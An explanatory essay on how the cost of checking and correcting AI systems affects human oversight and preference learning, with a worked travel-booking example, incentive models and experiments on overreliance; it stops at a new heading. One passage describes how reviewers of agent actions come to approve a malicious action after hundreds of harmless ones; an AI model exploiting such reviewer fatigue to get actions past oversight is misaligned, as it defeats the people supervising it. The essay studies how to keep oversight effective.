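# The Cost of Human Intervention in AI Delegation: Effects on Oversight and Preference Learning

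## Delegation, intervention and what an intervention costs

Delegating to an AI system means letting it choose and act on a person's behalf while the person keeps some power to correct it. People do this when a program sorts their email, writes and runs code for them or orders their groceries. Correcting the system usually has a cost. Checking what it did takes time, answering its questions interrupts other work, and reversing an action may incur a fee. These costs affect how often people intervene and how much the system can learn about their preferences from those interventions.

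*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), separates the delegation of action from the delegation of discretion, meaning the judgment about how to do the task. A seatbelt takes over an action. An AI agent also takes over discretion, because it receives a goal, works out its own steps and carries them out through other software. A person checking an agent therefore has to check both its judgment and its execution.

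### The booking assistant

A traveller might delegate booking her business trips to an AI assistant. She enters a destination and a date, and the assistant picks a flight and a hotel, pays for them and adds the booking to a list. She can inspect a booking, answer a question if the assistant sends one before paying, or change the booking afterwards. Each of these is an intervention, meaning any human action that checks or changes what the machine does.

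Monitoring means looking at and understanding what the machine is doing, at a cost m whether or not the person then changes anything. Asking means the machine requests human input, at a cost k. Overriding means replacing or stopping the machine's action, at a cost c. When the traveller monitors, she learns what the assistant chose. When she answers a question, the assistant learns something about her. An override changes the booking and, as a by-product, gives the assistant evidence about her wishes.

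Monitoring and overriding are human-gated because the traveller decides when control passes to her. Asking is machine-gated because software decides when to involve her. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which an uncertain agent sends its request to a coordinating program, which decides whether to pass it on to a human. The coordinating program can also start a review itself, for example when costs mount up. Silence is the absence of an override for any reason. For example, the traveller may have liked the booking or never opened it.

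The preference gap, G, is how much better the person's own choice would be than the machine's, judged by the person's preferences. Suppose the assistant books a 6:10 flight for €90. A 9:40 flight costs €120, and the traveller would pay up to €50 to avoid the early start. The later flight costs €30 more and is worth €50 more to her, so G is €20. If the assistant has found a better connection that she would have overlooked, G is negative. G excludes the cost of intervening, and she usually does not know how large G is until she has looked. Comparing G with m, k and c requires a common unit. If she values her time at €30 an hour, ten minutes of reading makes m €5.

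### Kinds of cost, and who pays them

| Kind of cost | In the booking case | Where it mainly enters | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Careful reading of one booking leaves less concentration for the next | m | Traveller |
| Effort | Comparing fares, filling in a change form | m and c | Traveller |
| Delay | The fare rises while the assistant waits for an answer | k | Employer |
| Switching between tasks | A question arrives in the middle of a meeting | k | Traveller and employer |
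| Fee or required justification | The airline charges for a change; the employer wants a written reason | c | Employer pays the fee, traveller writes the reason |

A reviewer's attention is limited, so each check leaves less of it for others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards, programs that pause an agent's risky actions until a human approves them. One guard's reviewer gets five requests and reads each one. The other's has approved some three hundred harmless actions by the time a malicious one arrives, and approves that too. The paper's results come from modelling on scored data, not from a study of human reviewers, but the burden of one more check, unlike a fixed fee, still depends on how many checks the reviewer has already made.

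*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a review of AI-assisted software engineering, defines the "oversight burden" as the cumulative effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what the AI produces. According to some of the practitioner reports it covers, this effort exceeds the effort saved. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) breaks the burden down differently, into how often a person must intervene, how long supervision takes, how hard the decisions are, and how much accountability or audit work comes with them. It then divides the total by the burden of doing the task unaided, so a ratio above 1 means that delegating is more work than doing the task alone. If the traveller needs 40 minutes to book a trip herself and 10 to supervise the assistant, the ratio is 0.25, counting only minutes.

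Such a ratio helps someone decide whether to delegate. It is less useful for predicting whether the traveller will check Tuesday's booking, because that depends on how much effort the check takes and what she expects to find. The ratio also combines reading with repairing, and a design change can make one easier without affecting the other, which is why m, k and c are kept separate.

Who bears the cost of an intervention matters as much as its size. If the employer pays the airline's change fee, the traveller can change the 6:10 flight at no expense to herself, and will change bookings she would have kept if she had to pay the fee. If the employer also requires a written reason, each change takes her some effort. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work of overseeing AI agents generally falls almost entirely on users, whom providers tell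 to review and double-check without giving them the means to do so.

The burden of reviewing an agent's actions can shift from users to the developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) concerns a coding agent whose users previously approved its actions one at a time. The company made an automated classifier the default reviewer on several subscription plans and stopped charging those subscribers for the extra computation, so the developer now spends money on review that used to take users' attention.

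Costs also differ in origin. Some are inherent in the task. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability (how difficult and expensive it is to validate a result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo it) among the characteristics of a task. The traveller can verify a departure time at a glance but would have to sleep in a hotel room to verify that it is quiet. Other costs are designed, sometimes for good reasons. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic friction", such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or requiring explicit verification before a consequential step.

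The effect of friction depends heavily on which action it applies to. Requiring a reason to approve a booking makes careless approval harder, while requiring a reason to change one makes correction harder, which may be what an employer who wants fewer changes intends. Whether a cost is inherent or imposed also depends on whose position is considered. For example, a non-refundable fare is a fixed fact for the assistant's developer but a commercial decision for the airline.

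### One click, and a free override that comes too late

Suppose the assistant sends the traveller an itinerary for approval. She can approve or reject it with one click, but understanding it takes ten minutes because the fare conditions run to several pages. The request has a small k and the click has a negligible c, but those ten minutes make m €5 at her rate. She can approve the itinerary without reading it, and the record will show the same approval as if she had read it.

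The reading can take far longer than ten minutes. Passi and Singh describe a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Reading also doesn't guarantee understanding. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants with a verbose display of an agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

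Checking only the result takes less effort than checking the procedure, but it can mislead. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its figures fell within the accepted tolerance. The researchers discovered only when they went through the procedure that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group and had come close to the right average by luck.

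Anthropic's figures are consistent with the idea that clicking "approve" takes little effort and reading carefully takes much more. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, yet they reject 39% of the plans it submits. The approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. However, Anthropic used these data to support a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code.

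In the opposite case, the assistant lets the traveller change any booking at no charge, with two taps, so c appears to be zero. But she reads the list in the evening, and the hotel's cancellation deadline passed at noon. The preference gap is as large as it was in the morning, and an override can no longer recover any of it. The override is unavailable for this booking, so it should not be counted as an intervention with low c. To override in time, she would have had to look before noon, and having to monitor to a timetable adds to m.

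Passi and Singh likewise argue that, for agents in general, a user who detects a failure only after the run has ended has less chance to intervene effectively, or none. Watching during the run preserves that chance, but the user must then interpret a fast-moving record while the agent is still acting.

### What makes an intervention feasible

Both cases show that an intervention can be impractical even when its last step takes little effort. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions more fully, in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It uses "intervention" more narrowly, for the action a person takes once monitoring has revealed a risk, and treats monitoring as a separate process with three preconditions: the relevant cues must be available in time, the person must notice them, and they must interpret them correctly.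 If the assistant's list shows prices but no departure times, the first precondition is not met, however diligent the traveller is.

Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for the action itself, capability and feasibility. Capability covers the person's authority, skills, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with others who share the job. Feasibility covers how often the intervention is necessary, how much mental load, time or physical resource it takes, its financial cost and effect on reputation, how urgent it is, what harm a wrong intervention or none at all could do, and which policies govern it. A traveller who could afford the change fee may still hesitate if frequent changes make her look difficult to her employer, or if she fears losing the only seat left.

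An account based on costs does not cover every obstacle in this scheme. A traveller without permission to change bookings will not change them whatever the fee, and one who never saw the departure time has not weighed whether to change the flight. In either case, her silence is no evidence of whether she minds early flights. Gaube and colleagues also list the *perceived costs* of errors and interventions among the influences on how people interpret cues. A high override cost may therefore lead the traveller to persuade herself that the 6:10 flight is fine, in which case m and c are less independent than the notation suggests.

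The evidence behind the framework is conceptual. Its creators applied a template based on it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They did not measure whether anyone intervened more often or prevented more harm.

The Data & Society primer draws a similar list from fieldwork: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention, which depends on the other three. Passi and Singh add that products fall short because builders supply a confirmation prompt, which is often easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. In the terms used above, this lowers c but leaves m unchanged.

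One way to avoid intervening is to give the agent detailed instructions beforehand. This also takes effort, since a traveller who must spell out every condition has already done much of the booking herself.

### What a correction does besides correcting

Preference learning means using a person's choices, corrections, ratings or statements to infer what they want. A reward is a number that scores an outcome by how much the person wants it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A prior is the set of probabilities the machine assigns to the person's possible preferences before it receives a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the updated set afterward.

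Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that the traveller minds early departures, and that travellers who mind them would change a 6:10 flight eight times in ten, while other travellers would change it two times in ten. If she changes the flight once, the probability that she minds rises to 80%, and the assistant can adjust its policy towards later flights.

An intervention corrects the current action and provides evidence for later ones. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a chair leg. When a person pushes the arm onto a better path, the robot finishes the current task correctly and retains the correction for future rounds.

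Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested how informative such evidence is, using 876 corrections by 120 people. They trained a value function, a score for the robot's behaviour that approximates the person's own evaluation, on two kinds of comparison. The first came from how people corrected the robot, and ranked the corrected path above the one the robot had planned. The second came from when people stepped in, and relied on the assumption that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse in their eyes just before. The first kind was particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and the second was good for forecasting corrections. Using both worked well on both tasks, even for people whose data the training had left out. The two tasks are stand-ins for a test against people's true preferences, which nobody can observe directly.

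Wang and Fitzgerald also caution against treating a correction as the person's ideal, because it shows only that she prefers the new behaviour to the old. The 9:40 flight, for example, may be the least bad one available.

Because an intervention both corrects the assistant's choice and teaches it what the user prefers, a cost that discourages intervening harms both oversight and learning. If the airline charges €25 for a change worth €20 to the traveller, she will probably keep the 6:10 flight, though the exact threshold for overriding also depends on what else she has at stake. Her trip is €20 worse than it might have been, and the assistant, having received no correction, may book the same flight next month. The assistant may still learn something when she doesn't intervene. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a method for training robots from interventions, also uses the moments without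 an intervention as evidence, although a fee makes those moments harder to interpret.

An intervention can also serve one of the two roles without the other. An override after the deadline is too late to change the outcome, but the assistant can still learn from it that she dislikes early flights. A hurried approval lets a bad action through and leaves a record that looks like consent. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. If developers count careless approvals as success and retrain on them, the system may come to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny further. Their position paper presents this as a possible mechanism and does not report a measured case.

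The cost of a correction also comes before its benefit. The traveller pays the €25 today, while the evidence improves her future bookings. If she expects to take the same route ten more times and knows that the assistant learns from the change, it may be worth making even at a loss on this trip.

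## When a person will monitor and override at a given cost

Suppose for now that the traveller cares only about the current booking and ignores what the assistant might learn for later trips. She first decides whether to open the booking. Opening it costs her m and lets her learn G. She then decides whether to change the booking, which would cost her a further c.

It is easier to work backwards, starting after she has looked at the booking. By then she cannot recover the monitoring cost m. Changing the booking gains her G and costs her c, so she overrides if G exceeds c and otherwise leaves the booking alone. Her gain from this point is the larger of G − c and zero, written max(G − c, 0).

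Before she looks she doesn't know G, only how often gaps of each size occur. What she can expect from looking is the average of max(G − c, 0) over those possibilities, each weighted by its probability. She monitors only if that average exceeds the cost of looking:

E[max(G − c, 0)] > m

If the assistant makes a better booking than the traveller would have, that booking counts as zero in this average, because she would leave it alone. So an assistant that chooses better than she does on average can still be worth checking, provided it sometimes makes a large enough mistake.

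### A fee on changes can end the checking

In a hypothetical example, the traveller takes two minutes to read a booking, so m is €1 if her time is worth €30 an hour. Of every 100 bookings, 90 are as good as what she would have chosen herself, 8 are €5 worse, and 2 are €50 worse.

| Preference gap G | Probability | Gain after looking if c = €1 | Gain after looking if c = €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.90 | €0 | €0 |
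| €5 | 0.08 | €4 | €0 |
| €50 | 0.02 | €49 | €40 |
| Weighted average | | €1.30 | €0.80 |

When a change costs €1, reading a booking is worth €1.30 on average and costs €1, so she reads every booking and corrects both kinds of error. When a change costs €10, reading a booking is worth only €0.80, so she stops reading and both kinds of error get through. Correcting a €5 error would no longer be worthwhile at that price. Correcting a €50 error would still leave her €40 better off, but she would have to read fifty bookings on average to find one, at a total cost of €50.

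She stops checking bookings at a fee below €10. For any fee c up to €5, checking is worth 1.40 − 0.10c, which equals m when c is €4. At a fee of €3.90 she checks every booking and changes one in ten. At €4.10 she checks none, so she changes none, even though both kinds of error would still be worth correcting if she knew about them. An employer who raised the fee from €3.90 to €4.10 to discourage a few marginal changes would lose every correction. In a company with many travellers the decline would be more gradual, because the value of their time varies and they would stop checking at different fees.

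Raising the fee by a euro reduces the value of looking by only ten cents, because she pays the fee on one booking in ten, while raising m by a euro makes looking a full euro less worthwhile. An employer who needs the €10 fee could therefore keep her checking by making bookings quicker to read. If reading took a minute and a half instead of two, m would be €0.75, just below the €0.80 that looking is worth. She would then read every booking and change only the ones that are €50 worse, which may be what the employer wanted the fee to achieve.

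The rule leaves out the option of changing a booking without opening it. Her own choice is €1.40 better than the assistant's on average, so if she could swap any booking for her own choice unseen, at €1 a time, she would gain €0.40 a booking, compared with only €0.30 from looking first. When this option exists, the general expression for the value of looking is E[max(G − c, 0)] − max(E[G] − c, 0), which subtracts what she could gain by overriding blind. She doesn't have the option here, because she cannot ask for a better flight without knowing which one she has and what else is on offer. To replace bookings unseen, she would have to make them all herself, and if that takes 40 minutes a trip, it costs her €20 rather than €1.

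### Better bookings, fewer checks

If the fee returns to €1 and the developer halves both error rates, to 0.04 and 0.01, checking a booking is worth €0.65, less than the fee, so the traveller stops monitoring. She is still better off than before the improvement, when she paid €1 to read each booking and another €1 to change one in ten, an average of €1.10 a booking. Now she pays no fees, and the uncorrected errors cost her an average of €0.70 a booking. Continuing to check would cost her €1.05.

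Her costs fall steadily as the assistant improves, but the number of errors in her trips does not. No errors reach her trips while she checks the bookings. Once the overall error rate drops below about 7.7%, she stops checking, and all the remaining errors get through. With the halved rates, one booking in twenty has an error that nobody corrects. If her employer bears the cost of a missed meeting, it has paid for a better assistant even though her trips have become worse.

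*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a similar condition for a worker who hands a task to an AI system and remains responsible for the result. If she checks the output and finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her benefit from checking is the AI's error rate, times the chance that she spots an error, times the net value of redoing the task (its value minus its cost). Her net benefit is this product minus the cost of checking. The cost of redoing the task corresponds to c, and the cost of checking to m. Since the error rate multiplies the whole benefit, she, like the traveller, has less reason to check a more reliable system.

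Their worker also chooses how hard to check, so her scrutiny can decrease gradually before it stops. But her choice of whether to delegate can change abruptly, and a slight difference in her ability or the AI's can move her from doing the whole job herself to handing it over unchecked. Access to the AI never leaves her worse off, because she can decline to use it, but it can leave her institution worse off. In one numerical example, success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution, so she stops checking when the institution would still want her to continue. This can happen even if the worker isn't lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI.

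### Paying someone else to check

Unlike the traveller, who does her own checking and keeps what it saves, an employee who reviews AI output for a firm bears the effort while the firm bears most of the cost of an error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this situation in a 2025 working paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates their argument and proves a more general version of the result.

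In their version, the AI gives a wrong output with probability p, and the worker decides how much effort to put into checking. More effort makes her more likely to catch an error, but each additional unit of effort burdens her more than the last. The firm cannot observe her effort, so it pays her based on whether outputs are correct, perhaps on a sample of tasks. Pay cannot be negative, so the firm cannot fine her for an error she missed. She knows p and the pay rule, and chooses the level of effort that is best for her.

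Paying a person to check an AI's work becomes more expensive as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose a full check catches every error and takes effort that the worker values at €1, and the firm pays a fixed reward for each correct output. If the AI is wrong with probability p, checking raises her expected pay by only p times the reward, because she earns the reward without checking whenever the AI is right. The reward must therefore be at least €1/p to make checking worthwhile. That is €10 when the AI is wrong one time in ten and €100 when it is wrong one time in a hundred, and the firm pays it on every task. Yin and colleagues prove that for a risk-neutral worker and any pay rule linear in accuracy, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the firm wants.

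The table compares this case with that of a person who checks her own output, also at €1 a check, and can correct an error for free.

| AI error rate | Smallest error worth checking for oneself | What the firm must pay per task | Smallest error worth that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10 | €10 | €100 |
| 5% | €20 | €20 | €400 |
| 1% | €100 | €100 | €10,000 |

Suppose the AI makes one error in every hundred tasks, and each error costs the firm €5,000. Checking saves €50 a task and takes €1 of effort, yet the firm won't pay for it, because the only reward that would get the worker to check is €100. Checking is worth fifty times what it costs here, unlike in the traveller's case, where she stopped once it was no longer worth its cost. The firm would pay €1 for it if it could tell whether the worker had done it.

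According to an article in Knowledge at Wharton, firms in this position may rationally delay adopting a better AI system, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related pressure in a separate model. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay her more to stop her shirking.

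The paradox's reach depends on the pay rules a firm can use. Better-designed bonuses help somewhat. Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based on accuracy alone, required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. But if the worker is risk-neutral, the minimum they can prove rises only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. That minimum doubles as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the minimum for linear pay rises tenfold. The paradox also depends heavily on the ban on negative pay. A firm that could fine the worker €100 for each missed error would give her the same reason to check at an error rate of 1% without paying €100 on every task.

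Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant wrong AI outputs among the worker's tasks with some fixed probability and pay her a bonus for each one she catches. If 5% of tasks carry a planted error and the bonus is €20, checking earns her €1 a task on average, however reliable the AI is on the remaining tasks. A bonus slightly above €20 is then enough to make checking worthwhile for her, and the firm pays a little over €1 a task instead of €100. The scheme works only if she cannot recognise a planted error without doing the check. When they tested it on survey and protein data, they assumed a formula for how workers respond to pay, so the test provides little evidence about how real reviewers would behave.

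Another remedy, available to the traveller as well as the firm, is to make inspection faster or easier. Cachon argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that anything which does this improves the outcome, and that knowing when to leave a task to the AI is a skill in its own right. That skill is most useful when the AI fails in predictable places. Suppose the developer has halved the error rates and all the remaining errors are on trips with a connection, which make up a fifth of the total. Among those trips, 20% are €5 worse than they should be and 5% are €50 worse, so looking at one is worth €3.25. If the traveller checks only these trips, she catches every error and her cost falls to €0.25 a booking, compared with €0.70 if she never looks. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) build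 a similar idea into contracts, where a cheap, coarse signal determines whether a detailed evaluation is worth paying for.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Long before AI agents existed, economists described supervisors who approve what they haven't examined. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal, such as a board of directors, hires an agent to find a project. Each can put effort into learning what the candidate projects would yield. The agent then recommends one, and the principal may overrule him.

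If the principal has informed herself, she picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves the agent's recommendation, because she expects to gain something from it and at least one of the other projects is bad enough that she would not choose blindly. The traveller leaves bookings she hasn't opened in place for the same reason. The principal always keeps her right to decide, but when she is uninformed the agent in effect makes the decision. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who take no interest in the annual report until it arrives, and then have no time to do anything but approve it.

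How much effort she puts into informing herself depends on what she stands to gain from it. Let B be her profit from her preferred project, α the fraction of B she expects when the agent chooses instead, and e the probability that the agent has found something to recommend. Being informed is then worth (1 − αe)B to her, and she adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds. If B is €100 and the agent always has a recommendation, being informed is worth €20 when α is 0.8 and €5 when α is 0.95. She therefore supervises an agent less when his interests are closer to hers, just as the traveller checks a better assistant less.

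Aghion and Tirole also consider contingent delegation, in which a principal lets the agent go ahead but can reverse him afterwards at a cost. She reverses him only when the loss is larger than that cost, as a legislature might remove a president by impeachment. A €10 change fee would give the traveller this kind of control if she knew about each error, since she would reverse the €50 errors and let the €5 errors pass. But at that fee she doesn't check the bookings, so she never learns which ones to reverse, and the assistant in practice decides everything even though she keeps the right to correct its large mistakes.

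One of their results applies less easily to AI. When the principal has less attention to spare, for instance because she has too many subordinates, she supervises less and approves more poor projects. But she may still be better off, because an agent who expects less interference has more reason to look for good projects. A human subordinate can lose motivation when his boss keeps overruling him, but a booking program may search just as thoroughly whether or not anyone changes its bookings. If so, the traveller loses control without getting a more diligent search in return. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a principal who chooses between a human and an AI agent, and who must weigh the AI's better-aligned choices against the need to keep a human agent motivated to learn.

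### Where the premises give way

The two-stage rule assumes that a person knows her costs, has correct beliefs about how often the machine errs, and considers one task at a time. Experiments are needed to show whether people behave even roughly this way, but there are already reasons to doubt each assumption.

A traveller often can't tell how long a check will take or what a change will cost until she starts. Two minutes of reading can turn into ten when the fare conditions are complicated, and she may not see the change fee until she opens the form. Uncertainty about the fee can make looking more worthwhile. If the fee is equally likely to be €1 or €19, looking is worth €0.96, compared with €0.80 for a certain fee of €10, because she can make the change when the fee is low and drop it when the fee is high. A deeper difficulty is that working out whether a two-minute check is worthwhile could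 take two minutes. People may settle into roughly the right habit through experience, without doing the calculation, but this requires experience of the errors, and someone who has stopped looking gets little of it.

So beliefs seem to me the weakest of the three premises.

Large errors are rare by assumption, which makes them hard to learn about. If two bookings in a hundred contain a €50 error, a traveller who reads fifty of them has a 36% chance of meeting none. If she concludes that such errors don't happen, checking appears to be worth only €0.32, and she stops checking. After that she will discover her mistake only if a bad booking spoils a trip badly enough for her to notice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they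 are, partly because they don't explore enough. People may also generalise badly from what they do see. The main hypothesis of *Human Learning about AI* (2024) is that people judge an AI system by the features of a task that matter for human performance. A traveller who saw the assistant handle a difficult three-city fare might then wrongly assume that she could trust it with a simple return flight.

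In Qi and Wang's model, a worker with limited capacity decides how much effort to give each project she carries out with an AI system. If she judges the system's capability correctly, a larger and more capable system always improves their joint output. If she overrates it, she withdraws too much effort, and over some range a better system makes the joint output worse. If she underrates it, output still improves, but more slowly.

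The harmful case can also occur in the booking example. Suppose the fee is €1 and the developer cuts both error rates by a tenth, but the traveller believes they have halved. She stops checking, and her cost rises from €1.10 to €1.26 a booking even though the assistant has improved. Underrating the assistant also costs her money. If the rates have halved but she still believes the old ones, she keeps checking and pays €1.05 instead of €0.70, though she catches every error. An employer who cares mainly about errors would prefer the sceptical traveller. Similarly, Qi and Wang find that a firm's profit can rise when workers underrate the AI and put in extra effort.

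Mistaken beliefs about the AI's capability weaken the claim that people stop checking at the right point more than the claim that they stop checking at all. Huang and colleagues report that the main patterns in their model persist when workers misjudge that capability.

Checking one task affects how well a person can check later ones, which a task-by-task rule leaves out. Attention runs down, so a traveller with thirty bookings to review may do better to read five properly than to apply the rule to each. Checking also keeps her in practice. Someone who hasn't compared fares for a year may take longer to read a booking and miss more. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) finds that more AI assistance can become counterproductive when its model allows workers' skill to develop over time instead of holding it fixed.

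Like a correction, a check can also be useful on later trips, because she learns about the assistant's errors. After the error rates have halved, checking costs €0.35 more than it is worth on the current trip. It would still be rational if what she learns were worth more than €0.35 on later trips.

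## How people respond when stepping in is costly

If people follow the two-stage rule, they should leave more to the machine when stepping in takes more effort, and check less when the machine is likely to be right. Experiments give some support to both predictions, but they also show people keeping decisions they would do better to delegate. Most of these experiments hold the effort of stepping in constant and vary something else, such as pay or information. Only two of the studies below vary that effort, one with a human delegate and one with a rule-based hospital system.

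### Accepting advice to save effort

Overreliance means accepting a machine's advice when one's own judgment would have been better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain it without assuming that people are gullible or misinformed. In their model, a person sees an AI system's answer and either accepts it or works out her own. A correct decision adds γ to her payoff and a wrong one subtracts β. The effort of working out an answer subtracts λ, whether or not she gets it right. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and she is right with probability P_H if she works out her own answer.

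Compared with accepting, deciding for herself gains her (P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β) on average and costs her λ. She therefore accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer pays 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort is worth 1p to her. The last term is then one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time, she accepts advice from any system that is right more than about 63% of the time. She loses nothing by this overreliance, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her, but it is a problem for whoever needs the more accurate answer.

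λ covers parts of both m and c, since she cannot replace the AI's answer without first working out another. Holstein and colleagues propose to offset it with a bonus θ, which she earns only if she decides for herself and is right. The condition becomes P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β), and the distortion disappears when θ equals λ/P_H, which is 1.25p in this example. A larger bonus pushes her too far the other way.

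The researchers gave 180 people in the United States five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence, and each person either accepted the answer or went to a second screen to choose a category. People were more accurate than the AI on ten of the pictures, less accurate on another ten, and about equally accurate on the rest. One group of 60 earned 6p for every correct answer, whether or not they had accepted the AI's. Another 60 earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 3p bonus for each picture they got right on their own. The last 60 also earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 6p bonus for deciding alone, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

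| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer, all pictures | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where the AI was more accurate | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted it where people were more accurate | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people were more accurate | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

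The bonus strongly affected how often people accepted the AI's answers. In the group with the selective bonus, people accepted 10.1% of answers when a bonus was on offer and 45.2% when it wasn't, which is close to the rate in the group without any bonus. Offering the bonus on every picture led people to reject the AI's answers too often, as the formula predicts. With a reward of 3p and a bonus of 3p, the person in the example above would refuse advice even from a perfect system.

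People who earned the bonus on every picture often chose to decide alone and then gave the AI's answer anyway. They did this 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some may have honestly agreed with the AI, but some participants wrote that they did it to collect the money.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain than the effect on acceptance. Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in overall accuracy were highly significant but only about a tenth of a standard deviation. An ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 could not distinguish a gap that small from chance. There was also less overreliance to reduce than one would infer from the 50.5%, because people without a bonus already rejected the AI's answer on most of the pictures where they had the advantage.

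The experiment varied pay but gave everyone the same task and time limit, which were the source of the effort. In the model, a bonus and a reduction in effort can shift the condition by the same amount. The experiment did not test whether people treat the two as equivalent, because no group had an easier way to work out an answer.

### Checking less when the machine is confident

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured effort directly. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement, they saw a Google link and an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so statements rated 70% likely to be true were true about 70% of the time. Participants earned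 35 cents for each correct answer, and their chance of winning another $20 rose with their accuracy.

Participants averaged 47 seconds per statement, but spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain a statement was true than when it rated the odds as even. Some of that gap may come from the statements themselves, because the ones the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. To separate the AI's influence from the statements' difficulty, a second experiment in September 2024 had about 2,000 people judge some statements with the AI's assessment and others without it, in random order.

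Seeing the AI's assessment cut the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements on which people consulted an outside source from 69% to 63%. People saved about seven seconds when the AI rated a statement as more than 75% likely to be true, four seconds when it rated it below 25%, and only one second in between, where the rating gave little information. They saved the most time where checking was least likely to change their answer, as the two-stage rule predicts when looking becomes less useful but takes the same effort.

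The same people nevertheless rejected the AI's view too often. Whenever its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. When the AI was exactly undecided and could only have guessed, they were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to people's overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting this would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and this miscalibration was worst among participants who had not looked anything up.

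This seems to contradict the photograph experiment, in which people accepted half of the AI's answers, but only the photograph task made rejecting an answer more work than accepting it. Accepting took one click, while rejecting meant going to another screen and picking from 16 categories. In the fact-checking task, everyone had to enter a probability on a slider, and moving it away from the AI's figure was no more work than moving it to match. So c was close to zero, and the only effort people could avoid was m. They avoided some of it but still overrode the AI's answers.

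The lost effort did little measurable harm. Across all statements, the chance that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. It fell by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. Effort can fall much further in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%.

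Less effort from people does not always make the answers less accurate. In one arm of the second experiment, the system decided the statements the AI was confident about and left the rest to people, who still saw the AI's assessment. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9%, and people's time per statement fell by more than half.

The 2026 revision adds a projection for GPT-5.6 Sol, which classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly when it can search the web. If people responded to its assessments as they did to GPT-4o's, accuracy would fall to 83.0% when they made the final decision. They might defer more to a model they knew to be better, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test that.

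### Keeping control at a price

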